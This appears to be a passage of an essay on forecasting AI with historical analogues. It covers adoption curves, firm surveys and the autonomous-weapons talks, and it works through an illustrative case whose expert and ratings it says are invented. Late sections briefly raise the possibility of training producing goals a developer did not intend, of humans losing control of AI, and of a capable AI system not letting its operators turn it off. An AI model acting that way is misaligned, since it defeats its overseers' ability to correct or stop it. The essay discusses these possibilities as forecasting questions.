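Earlier technologies have so far been a poor guide to how quickly AI spreads. Americans took up generative AI (systems such as ChatGPT that produce text, images or code) several times faster than the Bass model of product adoption would have predicted with typical parameters. Forecasts from earlier products work best when several comparable products have finished spreading, imitation rates are stable, the forecaster knows the market size from another source, and the product changes little. AI comes closest to meeting the first condition and falls well short of the other three.

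### The personal computer and the internet as analogues

The two obvious analogues, the personal computer and the internet, have largely finished spreading in rich countries. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026) compares AI with them, using nationally representative surveys of Americans aged 18 to 64 about their use of generative AI at work and at home. In late 2024, two years after ChatGPT's release, 45% used generative AI. Among people with jobs, 27% had used it for work in the previous week, and 10% used it every workday.

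By comparison, according to the Harvard Gazette (2024), the internet had reached 20% of people after two years and the PC had reached 20% after three, the earliest point researchers could measure. Each count starts with the technology's first mass-market product. AI's lead is smaller at work than overall. In an earlier version of the paper, Bick and colleagues put weekly use at work at 23% and concluded that AI had spread there only as fast as the PC.

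The comparison with the PC makes AI adoption look more impressive than it is, because households had to buy a PC, while people can try ChatGPT for free on devices and internet connections they already have. A free website might be a better analogue, but the websites that people remember are mostly the successful ones.

Another approach is to extrapolate the trend across many technologies. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* reports that the time a technology took to reach 70% of US households fell from about 40 years in 1900 to 17 in 2000. If that trend continued, a technology launched in 2022 would take about 14 years. But the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* reports that 62% of Americans surveyed were using generative AI by May 2026, three and a half years after launch. This figure counts individuals rather than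 households, but that difference can't explain much of the gap.

### Would a higher imitation rate have fixed the forecast?

The imitation rate, q, was already unstable before AI, since it was higher for newer electronics than for older ones. *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (2026) gives a still higher q of 0.8 for voice and AI input. It cites a 2022 publication for that figure, but a publication from that year can't contain much evidence about a product launched in November 2022.

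The table shows what each set of parameters would have predicted, generously assuming that everyone aged 18 to 64 eventually adopts. The q of 0.8 comes without a p, so the table pairs it with the published average of 0.03. The last two rows show curves chosen in hindsight to match the surveys.

| Source of the curve | p | q | Late 2024 | May 2026 | Late 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surveys | – | – | 45% | 62% | – |
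| Published averages | 0.03 | 0.38 | 9% | 19% | 65% |
| Newer electronics | 0.019 | 0.65 | 7% | 21% | 86% |
| AI estimate | 0.03 | 0.8 | 13% | 38% | 97% |
| Hindsight, everyone adopts | 0.30 | 0 | 45% | 65% | 91% |
| Hindsight, 65% ever adopt | 0.03 | 2.6 | 45% | 64% | 65% |

Raising q has little effect in the first two years because there are few users to imitate. Matching the surveys requires either a p ten times the average, or a q of 2.6 (about seven times the average) combined with a lower ceiling.

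How the two hindsight curves differ on 2030 is more informative than what they imply about how people influence each other. The same history is consistent with AI reaching nine in ten working-age Americans by then, or with almost everyone who will ever use it having already started. The curves aren't reliable estimates of influence, because they rest on two survey figures, and word of mouth that spread within weeks of the launch would look like independent adoption in surveys taken years later.

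### Forecasts whose dates have passed

Few published Bass forecasts of AI adoption are specific enough to score. *Toward a new AI winter?* (2026) notes that quantitative models of AI's spread are scarce, and its examples include a Bass study of AI patents rather than AI users. *Market Penetration Model for Autonomous Vehicles* (Lavasani, Jin and Du, 2016) bases its Bass forecast for driverless cars on the adoption of earlier technologies. *Scenarios for the Deployment of Automated Vehicles in Europe* (2025), which also uses a Bass model, takes the market size from new-car registrations in the years when each level of automation is assumed to be on sale. The launch date has to be assumed because the Bass model doesn't predict when a product will launch.

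The market research firm EMARKETER made two forecasts whose target dates have passed, though neither is known to use the Bass model. *Generative AI adoption climbed faster than smartphones, tablets* contains one from June 2023, which predicted 77.8 million US users two years after ChatGPT's release. It counts people of any age who use generative AI at least once a month, according to the definitions reproduced in *Building Trust* (2024). The 45% found in Bick and colleagues' survey is equivalent to about 90 million people, so the forecast was about 14% too low. The true error could be larger, because the survey left out teenagers and people over 64, or smaller, because it may have included people who used AI less than monthly.

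An error of 14% is very small for a new-product forecast, but EMARKETER had seven months of data after the launch, which makes the task much easier. Its other forecast, in *The huge surge of new generative AI users will slow*, was that about 54% of people aged 18 to 34 would be users in 2025. That was probably too low, because use among everyone aged 18 to 64 was already 45% in late 2024, and EMARKETER regarded younger adults as the core users.

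American businesses have forecast their own adoption more accurately. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026, and that firms' expectations implied 22% would use it within six months. Use averaged about 21% in the six surveys from May to July, according to Census figures in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. The firms' forecast was off by about one percentage point, compared with three for a forecast of no change. Firms were predicting their own use only six months ahead, so this shows little about whether executives could forecast AI's spread over a decade.

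### Which firms count as users?

In the latest official figures, 25.0% of US employer businesses used AI in the two weeks to November 1, 2026, up from 17.3% a year earlier. Other published figures are up to 3.5 times as high.

| Source | What counts as adoption | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, all firms | Used AI in any business function in the past two weeks | 25.0% |
| Census Bureau, firms with at least 250 employees | The same, averaged over six surveys to October 4, 2026 | 40.7% |
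| Ramp, a company spending platform | A business in its data paid for AI in September 2026 | 55.9% |
| Executives in four countries | The firm actively uses AI | 69% |
| McKinsey, 97 countries | The respondent's organization regularly uses AI in at least one function | Nearly 90% |

The figure for large firms comes from *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026). *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares the Ramp, McKinsey and Census measures and explains that they describe different populations. Ramp's measure covers only the businesses in its own data and misses free tools. The 69% comes from *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia.

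A forecaster has to use one definition of adoption throughout, which is hard because the Census Bureau has changed its question twice. Until November 2025 it asked whether firms used AI in producing goods or services. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) describes how the share saying yes rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025, then jumped to about 18% when the Bureau asked about any business function. Fitting one curve across the break would treat a change of wording as a burst of adoption. In October 2026, following an executive order, the Bureau replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in the question. The share of firms reporting use barely moved, but *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that the share unsure of the answer rose to 13.9%. It does not establish that the new name caused the rise.

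### How large is the market?

In September 2026, OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* reported 1.2 billion weekly users. The following month, Alphabet said Google's Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users, up from 650 million a year earlier, according to PPC Land's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn, Alphabet says* (2026). Adding the two figures would double-count anyone who uses both apps.

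The Bass model needs the number of people who have ever adopted, which neither figure measures. That total can only rise, while weekly users can fall if people lose interest. Weekly users can also grow with no new adopters. If 2 billion people have tried a chatbot and the share who use it each week rises from 50% to 60%, weekly users go from 1 billion to 1.2 billion. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (2026) avoids this problem by measuring whether a household has ever used ChatGPT, because people who stop visiting the website may have moved to the phone app or to a rival.

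For other purposes, even weekly use is too loose a measure of adoption. In *GenAI's adoption puzzle*, Evans argues that a product people open once a week isn't really working for them, and prefers to count daily users. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's summary, nearly 90% of American generative AI users use it every week, but only a quarter use it every day.

The next table treats OpenAI's 1.2 billion as the number of adopters anyway, to show how much the forecast depends on the market size, m. It applies the published averages of p and q from September 2026. A market of 6 billion would include roughly everyone online.

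| m | Share reached by September 2026 | New users in the next year | Fastest growth | Users in September 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 60% | 0.19 billion | Mid-2025 | 1.8 billion |
| 4 billion | 30% | 0.42 billion | Early 2028 | 2.9 billion |
| 6 billion | 20% | 0.56 billion | Spring 2029 | 3.7 billion |

Depending on m, the eventual number of users, growth has either been slowing for more than a year or will keep accelerating until 2029. m changes the date when growth peaks because this forecast starts from a fixed 1.2 billion users, and m determines how far along the curve that number falls. In a forecast made from launch, m doesn't affect the date.

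*OpenAI projects 220 million paying ChatGPT users by 2030* reports that OpenAI has projected 2.6 billion weekly users by 2030. That total is impossible in the first row and slightly below the figure in the second. In *GenAI platform growth slows as search, shopping, and at-work uses dominate*, EMARKETER expects monthly users in the United States to rise from 152.9 million in 2026 to 189.3 million in 2030. This 24% increase is between the growth of the two hindsight curves, one of which has almost stopped growing while the other rises by about 40%.

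Early sales data usually can't determine m, the eventual number of adopters in the Bass model, though more data eventually would. *Accelerating the Adoption of Residential Solar Power Systems* (2026) fitted a Bass curve to early purchases of solar panels and tested it on later quarters. The average error was 47%, compared with 16% for a model of how individual households decide. The paper attributes the Bass curve's error to the early stage of adoption.

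Counting users may also get harder. Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* notes that Google has built AI into its search engine and Meta has built it into WhatsApp. If everyone who sees an AI answer in a search engine counts as an adopter, m is close to the number of people who use search engines, even though most of them never decided to adopt AI.

### A product that keeps changing

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. In one of its examples, the cost of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test fell 750-fold in less than 18 months, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents. Estimates vary with the task and level of performance, and *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier ones ranging from about threefold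 to 1,000-fold a year.

If Epoch AI is right that no other transformative technology has become cheaper this quickly, a forecaster can't find an analogue with a matching price history. This matters less for people who use free chatbots, which were free from the start, than for a company deciding whether to have AI read every document it receives. That use might be too expensive one year and cost almost nothing the next.

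Developers also replace their models within months. In the electronics data, q was lower for products that a new version would soon replace. This is weak evidence that AI would spread slowly, because a ChatGPT user gets the new model without buying anything and so has less reason to wait than a buyer who expects a better television next year. Replacement is more of a problem for estimating m, because each model can do things the last one couldn't. *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026) argues that a single curve with a fixed ceiling will therefore predict too little adoption, and uses three overlapping curves instead. Each has its own ceiling, speed and midpoint, so the forecaster must estimate nine numbers instead of three.

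The meaning of "AI" can change within a single series too. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026) fitted an S-curve to McKinsey's annual company surveys from 2017 to 2025, which cover everything from older machine learning to chatbots. The curve fitted poorly and gave a growth rate of 0.25 a year. For AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, the paper infers a rate of about 2.1 from one year of roughly eightfold growth. Going from 10% to 90% of the market would take about 18 years at the first rate and about two at the second. A forecaster could defend either rate as based on the history of AI.

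### Electricity, computers and the pace of economic change

A worker can start using AI years before it changes how much their company produces. Nine in ten of the executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues reported that AI had no effect on employment or productivity over the past three years, and those who used AI averaged 1.5 hours a week. Tabarrok reports that 95.7% of firms in the Census Bureau's winter 2025–26 survey said AI had not changed their total employment in the previous six months. Bick and colleagues estimate that workers use AI during 1% to 7% of all work hours and that it saves time equal to 1.4% of all work hours.

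The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect this gap to close slowly. In his slides for *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan writes that AI's transformative effects will unfold "over decades". He and Kapoor distinguish between inventing AI methods, building useful applications and getting people to adopt them, and argue that the later stages limit the pace. Electricity is the standard precedent. Factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor until they redesigned the factory around many small motors, which took decades. *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* gives a smaller and faster example from medicine, where doctors adopted AI note-taking within months but hospitals needed 18 to 24 months to reorganise their paperwork.

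The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) bases its AI adoption timeline on the spread of comparable earlier technologies. It warns that its projections rest on limited early data.

Critics reply that earlier technologies are poor precedents for AI. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that even the Industrial Revolution was too small a change to compare with AI. When machines replaced muscle power, people moved to work that used their brains, and it isn't clear what they would move to if machines replaced brain power as well. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens suspects that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true, and thinks it understates how much superintelligent AI could change.

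Narayanan and Kapoor can accept that people try AI quickly and still expect companies to reorganise slowly, so rapid growth in users doesn't settle this dispute. The two sides disagree about what caused the delay in earlier cases. With electricity, people had to work out the new factory layout, persuade owners to pay for it and retrain the workers. If AI systems can do most of the equivalent work themselves, the delay could be much shorter than any precedent suggests. But if the delay comes mainly from regulation, liability and managers' reluctance to hand over decisions, more capable AI won't shorten it much.

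The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues hold views closer to Narayanan and Kapoor's. On average, they expect AI to raise productivity at their firms by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7% over three years. Researchers will be able to score those forecasts in early 2029.

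## Do disputes over AI, and its unprecedented outcomes, meet the conditions?

Many disputes over AI meet the conditions under which analogues have helped forecasters. They involve identifiable parties and have only a few possible outcomes. A legislature passes a bill or drops it, and a union strikes over automation or settles. There have been thousands of disputes like these, and three of the eight conflicts Green and Armstrong studied were about employment. Events without precedent, such as machines surpassing humans in every ability or humans losing control of them, fail most of the conditions.

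A forecaster needs at least one past case that has ended, and preferably several. Some experts should know the cases first-hand, and the cases' outcomes should correspond to possible outcomes of the situation being forecast. The evidence is strongest for having several cases and weaker for first-hand knowledge. It should also be possible to score the forecast eventually, which doesn't make it more accurate but is necessary for finding out whether the method worked.

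### The talks on autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons identify, select and attack targets without human intervention. On November 21, 2026, the 128 parties to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed that a group of government experts would spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an international instrument on these weapons. The parties put off deciding whether the instrument would be legally binding, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The talks could therefore produce a binding instrument, a nonbinding one or none.

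The example below applies the five steps of structured analogies to this question. Its one expert and the similarity ratings are invented, so it illustrates the method and is not a real forecast.

The administrator first describes the target. Farge (2026) reported in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* that about 100 countries wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The CCW works by consensus, so any one country can block an agreement. Løvold (2026) describes the last night of the conference in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. At about 2 a.m. the draft's instruction to states was still to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. By 3:30 "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone.

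Løvold's newsletter belongs to Lex International, which ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) calls an advocacy group. A description based only on the newsletter would favour the countries that wanted a treaty, so the administrator should also show the draft to someone who accepts Russia's argument that existing law already covers these weapons.

The list of outcomes needs care too. At one stage in Geneva, delegates discussed an instrument with both binding and nonbinding elements, which a simple choice between "binding" and "nonbinding" would not cover. These options would:

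- A: by the end of 2028, the CCW's parties adopt a text with at least one legally binding provision
- B: they adopt a text with no binding provisions
- C: they adopt no text

Next, the administrator recruits at least five experts. Good candidates would be diplomats and military lawyers who took part in earlier weapons talks. Many people who worked on the 2008 cluster munitions treaty are probably still available, so the administrator could find experts with first-hand knowledge.

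Each expert then lists similar cases. Suppose one expert gives three:

- **Blinding lasers.** In 1995 the CCW's parties adopted a binding protocol against lasers designed to blind people permanently. Few armies had such weapons yet.
- **Landmines.** In 1996 the parties tightened the CCW's binding rules on mines but did not ban anti-personnel mines. Canada invited governments that wanted a ban to negotiate one elsewhere, and they finished it in 1997.
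- **Cluster munitions.** In 2006 the CCW's parties could not agree to negotiate a binding treaty. Norway started separate talks, which produced a ban in 2008. The CCW's parties went on working on a weaker protocol until 2011, when they failed to agree on it.

Only after listing the cases does the expert compare them with the target.

| Analogue | Main similarity | Main difference | Similarity, 0–10 (invented) | Closest outcome |
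|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster munitions | Many countries wanted binding rules and major military powers resisted | Armies had used the weapons for decades | 7 | C |
| Blinding lasers | The weapons were not yet in wide use | Major powers were willing to give them up | 6 | A |
| Landmines | Major powers wanted to keep the weapons | Mines were cheap, old and everywhere | 4 | A |

Finally, the administrator applies the rule. Cluster munitions have the highest rating, so this expert's forecast is C (no text). With five or more real experts, the administrator could take the most common answer.

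### How fragile is the answer?

If the expert had rated blinding lasers one point higher, the two cases would tie at 7, and the forecast would change to a binding text because the rule would break the tie using the landmine case, which also supports one. Counting the analogues or adding up their ratings would also give a binding text. The forecast shouldn't depend on one person's choice between a 6 and a 7, so it makes sense to ask several people.

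The wording of the question matters even more. The options above cover only what the CCW's parties adopt. If a treaty negotiated anywhere counted, all three analogues would point to a binding text, whatever their ratings. Farge reports that some observers and former military officers want states to consider a process outside the current framework, and Løvold thinks supporters will now have to go elsewhere. The separate talks on landmines took about a year and those on cluster munitions about 15 months, so a treaty by the end of 2028 would be possible if talks started soon. But the United States, Russia and China, the countries most likely to build the weapons, have not joined either of those treaties, so a forecast of a binding treaty could be correct even if the treaty didn't bind them.

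The cluster munitions case is also less similar than it looks. The CCW's protocol, which was weaker than the 2008 ban, failed in 2011 largely because dozens of countries, many already in the ban, rejected it. Autonomous weapons have no stronger treaty yet, so supporters might settle for a weak text. An expert who knew this might lower the rating, which is how first-hand knowledge could improve a forecast.

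All three cases are famous because they led to a treaty. An expert who searches for "treaties like this one" will miss talks that failed, such as the CCW's talks on anti-vehicle mines, which ended in 2006 without a protocol and belong on the list. The three cases also include no nonbinding result, so the rule could never forecast one. Yet the United States favours voluntary norms, and in 2019 the CCW's parties endorsed 11 nonbinding guiding principles on autonomous weapons.

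That suggests a simple rival forecast based on the forum's record. The CCW has passed no new law regulating weapons in 30 years, according to a Guardian report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026). This must leave out a 2003 protocol on clearing unexploded munitions. On this record, B or C looks more likely than A. Role-play would provide another good rival forecast, with people playing Russia, the United States, the Swiss chair and the seven countries that led the push for a treaty.

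Despite these problems, the question meets all five conditions. Several talks have ended, forecasters can ask people who attended them, the talks' results match the options, and anyone can score the forecast in January 2029.

### Nuclear weapons, the industrial revolution and human evolution

People who discuss whether AI will surpass humans or escape human control often compare it with nuclear weapons, the industrial revolution or human evolution. The table shows whether these analogues meet the same conditions.

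| Condition | Nuclear weapons | Industrial revolution | Human evolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished? | No | Largely, in rich countries | The rise of humans over other animals, yes |
| More than one case? | No | Many countries, but most copied earlier ones | One species of this kind |
| First-hand knowledge? | Yes, of arms control | No | No |
| Matching outcome? | Weak: people decide whether to use the weapons | Weak: people kept control of the machines | Closer, but nobody designed humans to serve apes |

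The nuclear case is unfinished, like that of the oil port at Milford Haven. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but as Vermeer (2024) points out in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, the risk of nuclear conflict remains. The case therefore does not yet show that humanity can live safely with a dangerous technology.

Vermeer also cites a nuclear forecast that was too high. President John F. Kennedy said that 15, 20 or 25 nations might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. By 2024 only ten had ever built or acquired them, and one of those, South Africa, had given them up. Kennedy was warning about something he wanted to prevent, and governments then signed a treaty against it. If the warning helped, its failure to come true doesn't show that it was unreasonable, though people may still exaggerate how fast dangerous technologies spread.

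The industrial revolution is a better match for some questions about jobs and growth than for questions about control, because steam engines couldn't make plans. Human evolution is a closer match on control, because a more capable species did take control from less capable ones, and the survival of gorillas now depends largely on what people decide. Some writers also use it to argue that training may not produce the goals a developer wants, since natural selection favoured people who had more children, yet people invented contraception. Both arguments rest on a single case, and natural selection, unlike an engineer, can't notice a problem and correct it.

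Three past cases would provide little evidence about probability, even if they were good matches. Suppose three cases resembled advanced AI exactly and none ended in catastrophe. If the true risk were 50%, three safe results would still occur one time in eight. The risk would have to be above about 63% for three safe results to have less than a 5% chance. With 20 safe cases, that threshold falls to about 14%. The historical record also can't include a technology that killed everyone, because no one would have survived to record it.

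The last problem is how to score the forecasts. A forecast that machines will surpass humans in every ability by 2040 can be scored if the forecaster says which abilities count and who will judge. A forecast that humans will lose control of AI is harder to score, because people might disagree for years about whether this had happened, and in the worst case no one would be left to score it. Each forecast would also produce only one result, which can't show whether the forecasting method is accurate.

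### What the analogies are still good for

An analogue can show that something is possible without showing how likely it is. One black swan disproves the claim that all swans are white, but estimating the share of black swans requires counting the white ones too.

The research group AI Impacts has used past cases in this way. Korzekwa's *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (2023) draws lessons from technologies that people held back from developing or deploying despite strong incentives. Its cases are geoengineering, nuclear power and human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* puts the value of geoengineering at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century. If that is roughly right, geoengineering is a strong counterexample to the claim that people always build whatever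 is valuable enough.

The AI Impacts list doesn't show that people will probably hold back from advanced AI. AI Impacts collected examples of restraint, so we can't use its list to estimate how often people gave in to temptation. Some cases are also ongoing. In the list, restraint over geoengineering continues to the present, but a government could end that restraint next year.

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, makes a broader case for analogies after reviewing 43 works that apply nuclear history to AI. Critics of the comparison point out that AI has uses throughout the economy, is hard to detect, and involves many private developers. Hatz replies that several uses of the analogy don't depend on close similarity. Nuclear history supplies examples of failed policies and concepts such as deterrence. It also makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. In the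 1940s, for instance, governments seriously considered handing control of dangerous nuclear activities to an international organisation.

Hatz adds that differences can be informative, because it is useful to learn that a successful nuclear policy is unlikely to work for AI. But that finding is useful only if it is right, and it is itself a forecast that nobody has scored. In another work in the review, the philosopher Toby Ord notes that Soviet spies got through the Manhattan Project's security, and argues that key AI ideas would leak at a similar rate even under equally tight security. The spying shows that secrets can leak from a closely guarded project, but using it to estimate a rate for AI is forecasting from one case.

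Vermeer avoids most of this problem by making the lessons conditional. If AI turns out to be dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on physical equipment that inspectors can monitor, governments could borrow from the international system for nuclear technology. If the risks are minimal, the looser governance of the internet might be enough. If AI is dangerous but easy to obtain, the governance of genetic engineering may be a better model. Vermeer doesn't use the past to predict which of these will be true. A policymaker can therefore prepare for several possibilities, though the analogues don't help them decide how much to spend on each.

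Scenario exercises don't need probabilities either. RAND's *Applying History to Inform Anticipatory AI Governance* (Lempert, Welburn et al., 2025) presents a workshop as a way to use both foresight and hindsight in policymaking. Participants considered two imagined futures for 2045 alongside three historical case studies. In one future, an AI tool supports direct democracy at every level of society. In the other, people augmented with AI live in harmony with people who are not. Such an exercise succeeds if it brings up a problem or an option that participants would otherwise have missed, whether or not the imagined futures are accurate.

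History can also correct assumptions about how institutions form. According to Käte Hamburger Kolleg Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, the system for limiting nuclear weapons consisted of the measures states would accept, which weren't always the most reliable. The last night in Geneva is a good example.

### Does the forecasting evidence transfer?

In *Taboo "Outside View"*, a post on the website of the Center on Long-Term Risk, Daniel Kokotajlo objects to the kind of reasoning that would recommend analogues for forecasting advanced AI because they beat unaided judgment in tests. He found that people had begun to use "outside view" for much more than forecasting from a reference class, including extrapolating trends, deferring to experts and dismissing ideas that sound weird. He roughly estimated that only about 20% of uses involved a reference class. The other methods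 benefited from the good reputation of reference-class forecasting without having earned it.

Kokotajlo lists analogy separately, as something like a reference class but with lower standards, because the cases may be few and less similar. He argues that the outside view would work much better for an AGI takeoff (a rapid rise in the abilities of artificial general intelligence) if there had been many takeoffs to learn from. He quotes someone who said that outside-view considerations are the only way to understand a takeoff, since nobody has ever seen one, and calls this "exactly backwards."

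There is some evidence that analogies help. The experts forecasting the eight conflicts did better on average with only a few imperfect analogies each, so a forecaster can gain something without a large, uniform reference class. But those disputes had ordinary outcomes, such as strikes and settlements, and the experts could match each analogy to one of them. An expert on AI takeoffs has no past takeoff to match. Kokotajlo doesn't reject analogies or reference classes, but he asks people to name the method they are using so that others can judge how much to trust it.

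*Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, a mailing-list exchange from 2005, records an early version of this argument. One participant said an outside view needs data that are close to independent draws from the same distribution, and that people tend to choose analogies after deciding what the answer should be. By that standard, there was no outside view of when AI would arrive. The other replied that looser comparisons can be useful too, and that bias doesn't make reasoning by analogy worse than the alternatives, because it can affect any kind of analysis.

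The risk that people will choose analogies to suit a conclusion is especially serious for advanced AI. Someone who expects disaster can cite human evolution, and someone who expects a manageable transition can cite the industrial revolution. The structured analogies method guards against this only a little, because the experts know which answer each case favours. Experts who forecast a dispute eventually find out whether they chose badly, but forecasts about unprecedented events may go uncorrected for decades.

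No method has a good record of forecasting unprecedented AI outcomes. A tested theory can sometimes replace precedents. Engineers landed people on the Moon without an earlier crewed landing to learn from, because they understood the physics and could test most of the equipment first. No theory of advanced AI is that well tested, so the lack of good analogues is a reason for wide uncertainty rather than confidence in another method.

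In a more recent dispute, *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* uses nuclear power and other cases of restraint to argue that existing institutions can hold back a technology for a long time. It also argues that regulators can prevent innovation much more easily than they can stop an existing technology from spreading. The cases support the claim that a long pause is possible, but showing that it is "more likely" would also require counting the technologies that regulators tried and failed to stop.

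An event can be new in one respect and ordinary in others, so a commenter on *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* went too far in objecting that "historical analogy is blind to unprecedented change". Forecasters can separate out the ordinary parts. They can ask, for example, whether a government would shut down a widely used AI system after a serious accident. Japan shut down its nuclear reactors after the Fukushima disaster, regulators around the world grounded the Boeing 737 MAX after two crashes, and the United States kept most of its reactors running after the accident at Three Mile Island. These cases are finished, forecasters can still ask people who made the decisions about them, and the outcomes match the possible answers to the question. But in all of them people could turn the technology off once they decided to, so none helps forecast whether an AI system more capable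 than its operators would let them turn it off.
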